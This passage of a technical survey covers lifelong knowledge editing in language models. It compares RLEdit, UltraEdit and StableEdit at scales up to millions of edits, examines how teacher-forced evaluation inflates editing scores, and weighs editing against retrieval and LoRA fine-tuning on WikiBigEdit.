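One remedy is to retrain the editor as the model changes. Li and colleagues did this after every three steps in runs of 8,000 edits, with 20 edits per step. On ZsRE with Llama-3-8B, retraining raised MALMEN's efficacy only from 9.9% to 12.2%, left MEND's at zero, and increased MALMEN's time per edit from 2.3 to 9.4 seconds. On Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN's efficacy rose from 46.6% to 57.0%.

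Staleness is therefore probably only part of the problem. A retrained editor has been trained on the current weights, but its training still scores each update as if no others would follow, so it never learns to leave the model editable. The first few steps may also have damaged the model before any retraining.

### Training on the whole sequence: RLEdit

Li and colleagues train their editor, RLEdit, on models it has already edited. Each training round starts from the original model and works through a sequence of batches. For every batch, RLEdit computes the gradient on the current model, turns it into an update, applies the update and measures the loss of the resulting model. At the end of the sequence, they add up the losses and adjust the editor once before starting the next round.

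The loss at each step has three parts:

- The first covers the current batch. It measures how unlikely the target answers are on equivalent prompts, and how far the model's predictions on unrelated prompts have moved from those of the original model.
- The second repeats these measurements for the previous ten batches. Their weight falls by 5% for each step back, so the oldest counts about 0.6 times as much as the current one.
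- The third penalizes large updates.

In a long sequence of edits, it is important to compare the edited model with the original as well as with the previous step, because small changes that each look acceptable could add up.

Li and colleagues describe RLEdit's training as reinforcement learning, in which the editor is an agent, the language model is its environment and the negative loss is its reward. The label is rather loose, because the loss is differentiable and the algorithm can adjust the editor by backpropagation rather than trial and error. The important change is training on a whole sequence of edits. Without it, efficacy after 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B fell from 88.7% to 0.6%. Leaving out the review of earlier batches lowered efficacy by just 0.03 points. Li and colleagues credit this review with helping RLEdit last beyond 10,000 edits, but their ablation stops at 2,000.

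RLEdit needs a lot of training data, at least half of the dataset in these experiments. CounterFact is so small that this left only about 10,000 facts to edit. RLEdit also generalized poorly on CounterFact. After 2,000 edits, it gave the new answer priority on 62.4% of reworded prompts, compared with 94.2% for AlphaEdit. When edits arrive in very small steps, training becomes unstable and often fails to converge.

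### UltraEdit: normalization without a trained network

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes the trained network, so it needs no training data. It keeps the least-squares step and a normalization step that MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit also use. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the normalization step "lifelong normalization".

For each edit, UltraEdit records the key k and the gradient g at the position of the target answer and joins them into one long vector, z. It then rescales every entry of z with the mean m and standard deviation σ of that entry over all edits so far:

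z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Suppose N edits have gone before and a new step brings n more, with mean z̄ and variance Var(z). UltraEdit updates its statistics as follows, where S is a running sum of squared deviations:

δ = z̄ − m

m ← m + δ · n / (N + n)

S ← S + n · Var(z) + δ² · Nn / (N + n)

σ² = S / (N + n − 1)

For example, suppose one entry has a mean of 2 over the first 100 edits and 3 over the next 100, with a variance of 1 in each batch. After the first batch, S is 99. For the second, δ is 1, so the mean moves to 2.5 and S becomes 99 + 100 + 50 = 249. The new variance is 249/199, or 1.25, and σ is 1.12. An edit whose raw entry is 3 then gets a normalized value of 0.5/1.12, or about 0.45.

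If the same jump came after 10,000 edits, the mean would move by only 0.01. All edits count equally regardless of age, so the statistics become steadier over time but slower to reflect a change.

UltraEdit then splits z̃ back into a normalized key k̃ and a normalized gradient g̃. The change it requests in the layer's output is:

r = −η‖k̃‖²g̃

where η is a learning rate. With the requested changes as the columns of R and the original keys as the columns of K, the update is the Δ that minimizes ‖ΔK − R‖² + λ‖Δ‖². This is a ridge regression with an exact solution:

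Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹

UltraEdit sets λ to 1, so if a step contained a single key with a squared length of 9, the update would produce 9/10 of the requested change. Normalization largely determines the size of that requested change. With Ma and colleagues' settings for Llama-3-8B, where η is one millionth, a typical r has a length of about 0.9 regardless of the scale of the raw gradients.

UltraEdit's formula looks like MEMIT's, except that λI replaces C₀, the term that protects existing knowledge. Gu and colleagues argue that normalization justifies this replacement because the covariance of normalized keys is close to the identity matrix. But their algorithm solves the regression with the original keys, not the normalized ones, so the argument doesn't apply to what UltraEdit computes. When Ma and colleagues removed the factor ‖k̃‖², the only place where the normalized keys enter the formula,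 their scores changed by just 0.47 points on average, so the benefit must come from normalizing the gradients.

The formula also doesn't contain the keys of earlier edits, which Liu and colleagues found very important to protect in AlphaEdit, so something else must explain why old edits survive.

### What happens without normalization

Ma and colleagues report that removing normalization makes performance collapse immediately. After 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, Mistral-7B's efficacy was 78.9% with normalization and 39.1% without it. But the unedited model also scores 39.1%, and the other scores without normalization match the unedited model's just as closely. In Gu and colleagues' ablation, UltraEdit's efficacy without normalization averaged 36.15% across three models, which is also the same as before any edits.

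So the edits had almost no effect on these models, rather than making them collapse into incoherent output. Ma and colleagues' measurements show the updates shrinking to nearly zero, probably because the learning rate had been chosen for normalized gradients. In their experiments, the variance of the raw gradients was at most about 10⁻⁴ in any direction, so a typical deviation was below 0.01, compared with about 1 after normalization. That makes the learning rate at least a hundred times too small for raw gradients, and a fairer ablation would raise it to compensate.

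Another ablation by Gu and colleagues is better evidence that the running statistics are needed. They kept normalization but froze the mean and standard deviation. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, efficacy fell to 1.1% and specificity to 0.07%, which shows that the statistics have to be updated as the model changes.

Early edits also appear to help later ones. Ma and colleagues ran the second half of an edit sequence with and without the first half, and the later edits succeeded more often when the earlier ones had already been made. Their other results give a rough idea of the effect's size. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit's efficacy was 79.1% for 400 ZsRE edits but 90.1% for 20,000. With ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, each edit makes the next one harder.

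### The theory of lifelong normalization

Ma and colleagues explain these findings as a feedback loop. More edits give better estimates of the gradients' mean and covariance, which lead to updates that are limited in size and nearly orthogonal to each other. These updates change the model slowly, which keeps the estimates accurate for the next step.

For the first part, they treat the running statistics as Bayesian estimates, with each step starting from the result of the last. They prove that the expected error in the mean shrinks toward zero as edits accumulate. Earlier edits act as extra samples, so the error is smaller in a run that has already made some edits than in a fresh one.

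Normalized gradients, which have a standard scale, and the ridge penalty together keep the expected size of each update below a fixed constant.

Subtracting the mean gradient makes the gradients of different edits nearly orthogonal. For example, the gradients (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96. If the mean over many edits is (5, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Without the subtraction, every step would move the weights in the shared direction, and these shifts would add up.

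The proofs assume that edits are drawn independently from one distribution, that gradients change smoothly with the weights and vary at least a little in every direction, and that certain averages stay finite. The most important assumption is that the drift of the gradients' mean and covariance from one step to the next shrinks faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

The argument depends heavily on the drift assumption. If drift shrinks as fast as assumed, its total over an endless sequence of edits is finite, so the gradients must eventually settle down. Ma and colleagues prove that small updates cause little drift and that updates stay bounded, but they don't prove that updates shrink, so the shrinking drift remains an assumption. Bounded updates could keep the drift going at a constant rate, and a running average that counts all edits equally would then fall behind.

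To test the assumption, they tracked how much their running estimates changed between steps in runs of up to 500,000 edits. The changes fell quickly and stayed small. This is weak evidence, because the update formula divides each new deviation by the number of edits so far, so the estimated mean would move less and less even if the true mean kept moving at the same speed.

The guarantee for the covariance is weaker still. With 100 edits per step and gradients of 4,096 entries, its error bound levels off at 40 or more times the largest true variance, so an estimate of zero would have a smaller error than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues consider the remaining error small because the variances are tiny, but the error should be judged relative to those variances. The estimates may well be good in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

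Orthogonal updates don't fully protect old edits either. If two edits have the same key but push the output in perpendicular directions, their updates are orthogonal, but the second still changes the output for the first one's key. In experiments on GPT-J, the cosine between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with normalization and moved well away from zero without it. This agrees with the theory for neighboring steps but doesn't test whether the last update interferes with the first.

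### StableEdit: warm-up and full whitening

StableEdit, Ma and colleagues' editor, adds two things to UltraEdit. The first is a warm-up of 2,000 edits before the main sequence, or 20,000 before the longest runs, so that the statistics can stabilize.

The second is full whitening. UltraEdit rescales each entry of the gradient separately and ignores correlations between entries. StableEdit estimates the whole covariance matrix Σ and computes:

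g̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(g − m)

Suppose two entries each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Rescaling them separately changes nothing. But the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they rise together and only 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. Full whitening divides the first component by 1.4 and multiplies the second by 3.2, so common directions no longer dominate the updates. It can also amplify noise wherever the estimated variance is too low, which Ma and colleagues suggest may be why StableEdit sometimes trails UltraEdit early in a run.

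They tested both additions on Mistral-7B with 17,000 WikiBigEdit edits. Values are percentages:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 78.9 | 72.6 | 47.4 |
| Without warm-up | 77.0 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Without full whitening | 75.1 | 69.6 | 45.5 |
| UltraEdit | 76.0 | 70.2 | 46.1 |
| Without normalization | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |
| Unedited model | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

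StableEdit without full whitening is essentially UltraEdit with a warm-up, but it scores slightly below UltraEdit. So in this test, the warm-up helped only with full whitening. This is plausible because a full covariance matrix takes far more data to estimate than separate variances.

The warm-up data doesn't need to match the editing task. Using counterfactual medical facts instead changed the scores on ZsRE and FEVER by an average of 0.43 points. When Ma and colleagues used 100 examples only to initialize the statistics, without editing the model, the scores changed by an average of 0.52 points. This supports their view that the warm-up works through the statistics rather than extra training. But 100 examples are far too few to determine a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows, so the benefit may require only a rough estimate of scale, not the accurate estimates central to the theory.

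StableEdit was also tested on a sudden change in the kind of edit, which violates the assumption of a single distribution. After a warm-up on ZsRE and 20,000 edits from another dataset, it reached 89.5% efficacy on 400 ZsRE edits, compared with 93.3% without the change. Because the warm-up had already included ZsRE, switching to a kind of edit that StableEdit had never processed would be a harder and more informative test.

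### Scores at 20,000 edits

Ma and colleagues compared the editors after 20,000 edits, made in 200 steps of 100. These are the ZsRE results, in percent:

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Mistral-7B efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.5 | 18.1 | 5.0 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 19.9 |
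| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| MALMEN | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 89.6 | 41.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 30.7 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 47.4 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 | 87.4 | 82.9 | 50.3 |

Efficacy on the other three datasets varied more. The WikiBigEdit runs had 17,000 edits and the others 20,000. Gu and colleagues built the UltraEditBench dataset for very long runs.

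| Method | FEVER, Llama | FEVER, Mistral | WikiBigEdit, Llama | WikiBigEdit, Mistral | UltraEditBench, Llama | UltraEditBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 39.1 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.2 | 23.8 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.4 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
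| MALMEN | 95.0 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 2.4 |
| RLEdit | 91.4 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 57.6 | 83.4 | 69.9 |
| UltraEdit | 95.4 | 97.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| StableEdit | 97.9 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 88.9 | 85.0 |

Only RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit work on both models and all four datasets. Normalization alone can't explain their success, since MEND and MALMEN also normalize and mostly fail. Ma and colleagues attribute those failures to trained networks that no longer fit the edited model. Normalization isn't strictly necessary either, at least on Llama, where AlphaEdit gave 86.1% of the target answers on ZsRE without it. However, AlphaEdit's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 38.9% to 26.3%.

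Small differences in these tables mean little. Three research groups ran AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20,000 ZsRE edits in steps of 100 and got efficacies of 86.1%, 77.7% and 74.3%, while RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit differ by about one point or less on that test. AlphaEdit's zeros on Mistral may reflect poorly chosen settings. UltraEdit's scores match those in its original paper to two decimals, so they probably come from that paper rather than an independent rerun.

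Gu and colleagues also ran WISE on Llama for 20,000 ZsRE edits, one per step. Its efficacy was 40.9%, barely above the unedited model's 36.8%, so WISE had kept very few of its edits.

Specificity on ZsRE, scored here as accuracy, is near 50% even for the best editors, but the unedited models do no better. Part of any improvement on FEVER comes from learning the expected format, because the edits use only two labels and an unedited model rarely produces either of them.

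### Half a million and 2 million edits

Only UltraEdit and StableEdit have detailed scores for 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy at 17,000 | Efficacy at 500,000 | Generalization at 500,000 | Specificity at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraEdit | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | StableEdit | 81.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraEdit | 76.0 | 71.8 | 65.6 | 55.4 |
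| Mistral-7B | StableEdit | 78.9 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 56.5 |
| GPT-J | UltraEdit | 73.8 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-J | StableEdit | 75.1 | 71.5 | 65.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | UltraEdit | 73.4 | 62.7 | 57.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StableEdit | 69.0 | 69.2 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

UltraEdit lost between 4 and 11 points of efficacy when the number of edits grew nearly thirtyfold. StableEdit lost up to 9 points but finished ahead of UltraEdit on every model. The difference is largest on Qwen, where UltraEdit dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits.

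For even longer runs, Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench from Wikidata facts. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the questions and checked a random sample. The dataset has just over 2 million items, each with an edit, a rewording and an unrelated question. After 2 million edits with UltraEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 83.5% for efficacy, 79.1% for generalization and 78.1% for specificity. Mistral-7B scored 81.7%, 77.3% and 77.1%. Ma and colleagues' curves show RLEdit and StableEdit also holding steady to 2 million edits.

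The specificity scores are odd because they rose with editing. Llama answered 27.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, 68.7% after 20,000 edits and 78.1% after 2 million. If the edits had affected only their targets, the score would have stayed at 27.2%. The rise of 50.9 points means that at least 50.9% of the unrelated answers changed, so locality would be at most 0.49 on the WISE experiments' scale, which measures the share of answers left unchanged.

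The changes were mostly improvements, so they did no harm in this test. This suggests that the edits teach the model something general about the dataset, such as which form of answer its questions expect. Some of the unrelated questions may also ask about facts that other edits had written. Either way, early edits may help later ones partly because the model has become better at this kind of question.

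The size of the matrices also suggests that edits have much in common. In Llama-3-8B, W has 14,336 columns, so it can map at most 14,336 independent keys exactly to arbitrary values. StableEdit changes seven such matrices, which is too few to store two million edits separately, so most edits must depend on patterns they share with others. A stream of unusual or conflicting corrections might therefore reach the limit much sooner.

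Speed is what makes runs of this length possible. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues measured these times per edit:

| Editor | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 6.02 |
| MALMEN | 1.44 |
| MEND | 1.12 |
| RLEdit | 0.22 |
| StableEdit, including warm-up | 0.10 |
| UltraEdit | 0.07 |

At these rates, 2 million edits would take about 39 hours with UltraEdit, 56 hours with StableEdit and 139 days with AlphaEdit. UltraEdit also needs less than a quarter of the memory of earlier leading methods. Gu and colleagues used it to edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

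All of the long runs with normalization used steps of 100 edits, so the run of 2 million edits consisted of 20,000 updates. These experiments don't show how long a model would last if errors were corrected one at a time. If the first step contains only one edit, UltraEdit's formulas leave the weights unchanged, because the mean of one edit is the edit itself and subtracting it leaves zero. A warm-up avoids that problem, but with steps of one, each update would still be computed from a single gradient.

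## Whether edits last in realistic tests, and whether retrieval or fine-tuning does better

Most tests of editing efficacy don't measure how often a user who asks about an edited fact will get the new answer, because the model never has to write the answer by itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, retested six editors by letting the edited models answer freely. For Llama-2-7B-chat, average efficacy after a single edit was 38.5% in this test, compared with 96.8% in the usual kind.

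### How the usual test gives away the answer

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Most editing tests use teacher forcing instead. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once, and reads off its prediction at every position of the answer. If the model gets one token wrong, it still receives the right one before predicting the next.

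Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The model first predicts "Beyoncé", but the test supplies the correct word, "BC", and the model continues with "Jean". It then predicts "is" instead of "and". After the test supplies "and", the model correctly predicts "Toby" and "Gad". Three of the five words match, so the model scores 60%. When it writes the answer by itself, it produces "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong.

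Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the answer. The test scores exactly as many tokens as the target contains, so anything the model would have generated afterwards doesn't count.

### QAEdit and free generation

To test editors on ordinary questions, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 items drawn from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. One item asks "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the target "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and the unrelated questions come from ZsRE. Unlike CounterFact's targets, QAEdit's are true, and the researchers edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly.

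Their evaluation method, called WILD, changes the usual test in four ways:

- The question comes after a short instruction to answer it, instead of alone.
- The model writes its answer freely, one token at a time.
- The model continues until it produces a stopping token, such as a period or a line break.
- Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the whole answer is correct, instead of a program counting matching tokens.

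The new dataset accounts for little of the drop. Averaged over the editors and three models, efficacy after one edit fell with free generation from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

To see which change mattered most, Yang and colleagues varied them separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B. Arranged in order, their efficacy scores show what each further change costs, in percent:

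| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| And free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| And a judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| And no cut at the target's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

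GRACE fails almost as soon as the instruction appears, probably because it relies on the last token's vector and the new prompt ends in "A:" instead of the question's last word. This is a serious weakness in deployment, where applications usually wrap the user's question in other text.

For the other four editors, performance drops most when the model generates text until it stops on its own. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly named Mary Kom when asked about nominations to India's upper house, but then added a statement about boxing at the Olympics.

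Some of this loss is less serious than a wrong fact, since the judge is told to mark a repeated answer as incorrect even though a user would still find the right name in it. The fourth row is a useful second measure because it shows how often the model at least begins with the right answer. For ROME, that happened 79% of the time, while 56% of its complete answers were acceptable. An editor that also taught the model to stop after answering might close part of that gap, and Yang and colleagues name this as a goal for future work.

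The usual test, which uses teacher forcing, also gives credit to models that haven't learned the edit. After a single edit to Llama-3-8B, GRACE scored 36.6% on reworded QAEdit questions with teacher forcing and 10.3% with free generation. Since reworded prompts mostly miss GRACE's codebook, most of those answers must have come from the unedited model. A teacher-forced score in the thirties can therefore mean that the edit had almost no effect.

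*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by varying prompts without changing their meaning and measuring how uncertain the model becomes. Editors that change the weights consistently increased that uncertainty, even after a single edit, so the usual tests probably overstate how reliable an edit is.

### A thousand edits in a row

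Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time, using questions that all the unedited models had answered wrongly. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| Method | Efficacy, usual test | Efficacy, free generation | Locality, usual test | Locality, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.5 | 22.9 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
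| GRACE | 36.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 52.6 | 7.2 | 74.3 | 10.4 |

With free generation, efficacy averaged 9.3% across all three models. The paper presents this as the average without fine-tuning, but its table shows that the figure includes fine-tuning. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, and the other methods together averaged about 3%.

Fine-tuning led, but it badly damaged the model's other answers. Fine-tuning here means training only on the target answer's tokens, one edit after another. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it kept 53% of the edits, but its locality, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, was only 7%.

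The older editors still did poorly with more edits per step. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 edits in one batch, and fine-tuning did best with one edit per step, but neither reached 30% on Llama-3-8B. MEND scored zero at every step size tried. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to write 100 edits in five batches of 20 and rechecked the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but declined sharply as MEMIT added more, and later batches worked less well from the start.

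WISE's locality is lower here than in earlier tests. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to the same model, it was 100%, even with free generation. Both experiments take their unrelated questions from the same pool, so the difference must come from the edits. Those questions come from Natural Questions, as do some of the QAEdit edits. WISE's router is probably worse at separating edited questions from unrelated ones when they share a style, as they would in a system that corrects answers to real users' questions.

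The GRACE result needs more caution. GRACE scored 36.8% in the usual test, almost exactly its score on rewordings that miss the codebook, which suggests that it retrieved hardly any of the 1,000 edits. But GRACE never overwrites a stored key, and a prompt identical to the edited one should always match it. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, who developed MEMOIR, found that GRACE kept all its edits after 1,000 steps on ZsRE. A problem with the settings in one of the two studies seems more likely than real forgetting.

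The broader lesson about scoring is well supported, but the experiments don't show whether newer editors work, because Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, RLEdit, UltraEdit or MEMOIR. Ma and colleagues, whose StableEdit results are among the strongest for long sequences, concede that token-matching scores may not always capture genuine editing, but they kept those scores to compare their results with earlier work. An efficacy of 72% after half a million edits is therefore good evidence that the weights encode a great deal about the edits, but it doesn't measure how often a user would read the right answer.

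### Two scores for AlphaEdit: 2% and 86%

Even with similar scoring, published results for the same editor can be very far apart. In the MEMOIR experiments, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 0.02 after 7,000 ZsRE edits. In the StableEdit experiments, it was 86.1% after 20,000. The two papers describe their tests as follows:

| | MEMOIR paper | StableEdit paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
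| Number of edits | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Edits per step | 1 | 100 |
| Updates to the weights | 7,000 | 200 |
| AlphaEdit settings | From the AlphaEdit paper | From the AlphaEdit paper |
| Efficacy | Performance on edited prompts, following WISE | Share of top predictions that match the target |
| Unrelated questions | Share of answers unchanged | Accuracy |

Both groups edited the Instruct version of LLaMA-3, although the MEMOIR paper shortens the name to "LLaMA-3" in its tables. The gap therefore can't come from one group using a base model and the other an instruction-tuned one.

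Differences in scoring are also unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups score unrelated questions differently, but their efficacy measures are much closer. An unedited model scores 36.8% in Ma and colleagues' test, and in the MEMOIR experiments a model edited with GRACE scores about the same on rewordings that miss its codebook. A model that scores only 2% must have stopped working, and no reasonable change in scoring would raise its score to 86%.

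The reported settings look similar. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 and used 25 gradient steps to find each target value, as in the original AlphaEdit experiments. They ran AlphaEdit through EasyEdit, a shared library of editing methods, so the code may differ. Some of the edits must also differ, because 15,000 edits used nearly all of the ZsRE samples in the MEMOIR experiments, while Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits.

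That leaves the number of edits per step as the largest documented difference. AlphaEdit changed the weights 7,000 times in one experiment and 200 times in the other. In shorter runs on the same model with one edit per step, its locality had already fallen from 0.94 after 100 edits to 0.56 after 1,000, while efficacy fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. MEMIT showed a similar weakness on LLaMA-2-7B.

AlphaEdit's formula suggests one way this could happen. Its ridge penalty applies to each update separately, not to the total change in the weights. Suppose 100 edits each push the weights by a small amount δ in the same direction. Writing them all at once changes the weights by 100δ, with a penalty proportional to 10,000δ². Writing them one at a time produces the same change, but the penalties add up to only 100δ² on the same scale. The total penalty is a hundred times smaller, so it does less to prevent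 drift. The term that protects earlier edits may offset some of this.

Step size as the cause is still conjecture, because neither paper reports AlphaEdit at both step sizes. There is also evidence that it can't be the whole explanation. With the same steps of 100, AlphaEdit failed almost completely on UltraEditBench and FEVER with the same Llama model, and on ZsRE with Mistral-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 16.3% on ZsRE. AlphaEdit can evidently fail within 200 updates too. Running the same code on the same 7,000 edits, once in steps of one and once in steps of 100, would test the effect of step size.

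Until someone does this, neither figure is a good general estimate of how long AlphaEdit lasts. But the lower figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to correct errors as they turn up, because it comes from making one edit at a time.

### The case against editing

Some researchers argue that lifelong editing is the wrong way to keep a model up to date, since a system can look up new facts when it needs them or learn them through ordinary fine-tuning. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, using WikiBigEdit, a benchmark they built for the purpose. Their co-author Tom Hartvigsen had earlier led the development of GRACE.

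WikiBigEdit contains 506,035 question-answer pairs from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. The pipeline that produces it is automatic, so it can continue to add new changes:

1. It compares two snapshots of Wikidata and separates facts that are new or changed from those that stayed the same. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Norway, capital, Oslo.
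2. It removes unsuitable facts, including those with several possible answers.
3. It pairs each changed fact with a similar one that has a different answer, to test whether an edit spills over.
4. It links pairs of changed facts into two-step questions. If the podcast is named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, the question asks who makes the thing that the podcast is named after, without mentioning the iPod.
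5. Language models turn the facts into questions and write two kinds of variation. One is a plain rewording, and the other imitates a character such as a pirate or a detective.

A final filter checks that each question contains its subject and relation but doesn't reveal the answer. The pairs fall into eight time intervals, each with 26,790 to 121,754 pairs.

The benchmark's changes are real edits to Wikidata, but not necessarily changes in the world. One question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, a medieval scholar. Facts like this had been missing from Wikidata rather than out of date. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can add obscure facts at least as much as whether it can replace old ones. Unedited models failed on about 82% of the questions.

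### Retrieval, fine-tuning and merging

Thede and colleagues compared four editors against retrieval and two forms of fine-tuning, on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The editors were ROME, R-ROME (a corrected version of ROME), MEMIT and WISE.

Their simple retrieval system stores every new question with its answer and a vector that represents the question's meaning. When a user asks something, it finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors and puts them in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

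Both fine-tuning versions train small LoRA modules on each interval's facts for ten passes. The second, LoRA-Merge, also averages the new module with the existing one after every interval, with a weight of 0.25. This limits how far any one interval can move the model.

| Method | What happened to the updates | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, R-ROME, MEMIT | Collapse within the first few hundred | None |
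| WISE | Steady decline to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 | Small |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Useful up to about 100,000, then a decline to the original level or below | None |
| LoRA-Merge | Slower at first, but best of the weight-changing methods after about 100,000 | None |
| Retrieval | Nearly perfect on stored questions through all 500,000 | Up to twice as long |

The editors' collapse and decline in the first two rows were measured on Llama-2-7B. Across the models, retrieval was nearly three times as accurate as the editors on the updated facts.

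The retrieval system's scores on variations are much better evidence than its nearly perfect score on the original questions. It had stored those exact questions with their answers, so it only had to find them again. It correctly answered 78.6% of plain rewordings and 66.2% of questions written in the style of a character. It probably handles rewordings much better than GRACE because, unlike GRACE, it gets its vectors from a separate model trained to recognize sentences with similar meanings.

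Retrieval became less accurate on rewordings of older facts as the store grew, because there were more irrelevant entries to retrieve instead of the right one. It also hardly helped with two-step questions. The system found both necessary facts only 10% of the time, probably because the question leaves out the subject that connects them. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them, so better search alone would not solve the problem.

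LoRA-Merge competes with editing more directly than retrieval does, since it also changes the model itself and adds no delay when the model answers. Training on later intervals even appeared to improve some earlier answers. But each round of training covered tens of thousands of facts, which suits a monthly update but not an urgent correction to a single fact. Retrieval can make such a correction by adding an entry to the store. The fine-tuning results also depended on module size, and larger modules were unstable and failed catastrophically on Mistral.

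The comparison shows that four early editors are poor choices for large updates. It leaves out every editor with strong results beyond 10,000 edits, so it doesn't show that editing in general is a poor choice.

### The editors' reply

UltraEdit and StableEdit have since completed the full benchmark without collapsing. After 500,000 edits, StableEdit's efficacy was between 69% and 75% on four models. Thede and colleagues' conclusion that current editors can't handle sequences of this length is therefore out of date, at least by the usual scoring.

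It is less clear whether the new editors do better than retrieval. Ma and colleagues compared StableEdit with other editors, not with retrieval or merging. StableEdit scored 63% to 68% on rewordings and 54% to 60% on questions in the style of a character, so retrieval is ahead on both. The gap may be larger than these scores suggest, because Ma and colleagues' scoring seems more generous. Unedited models got 25% to 39% of the original questions right in their test, but only about 18% in Thede and colleagues' check. The two groups used partly different models, so this comparison is rough.

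Two-step questions seem to favor editing. Ma and colleagues tested them after about 17,000 edits, and StableEdit improved on all four models. But its scores also rose on questions that the edits weren't supposed to affect:

| Model | Two-step questions, before | After | Gain | Gain on questions outside the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29.9 | 37.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
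| GPT-J | 21.8 | 37.8 | 16.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 36.5 | 14.4 | 12.4 |

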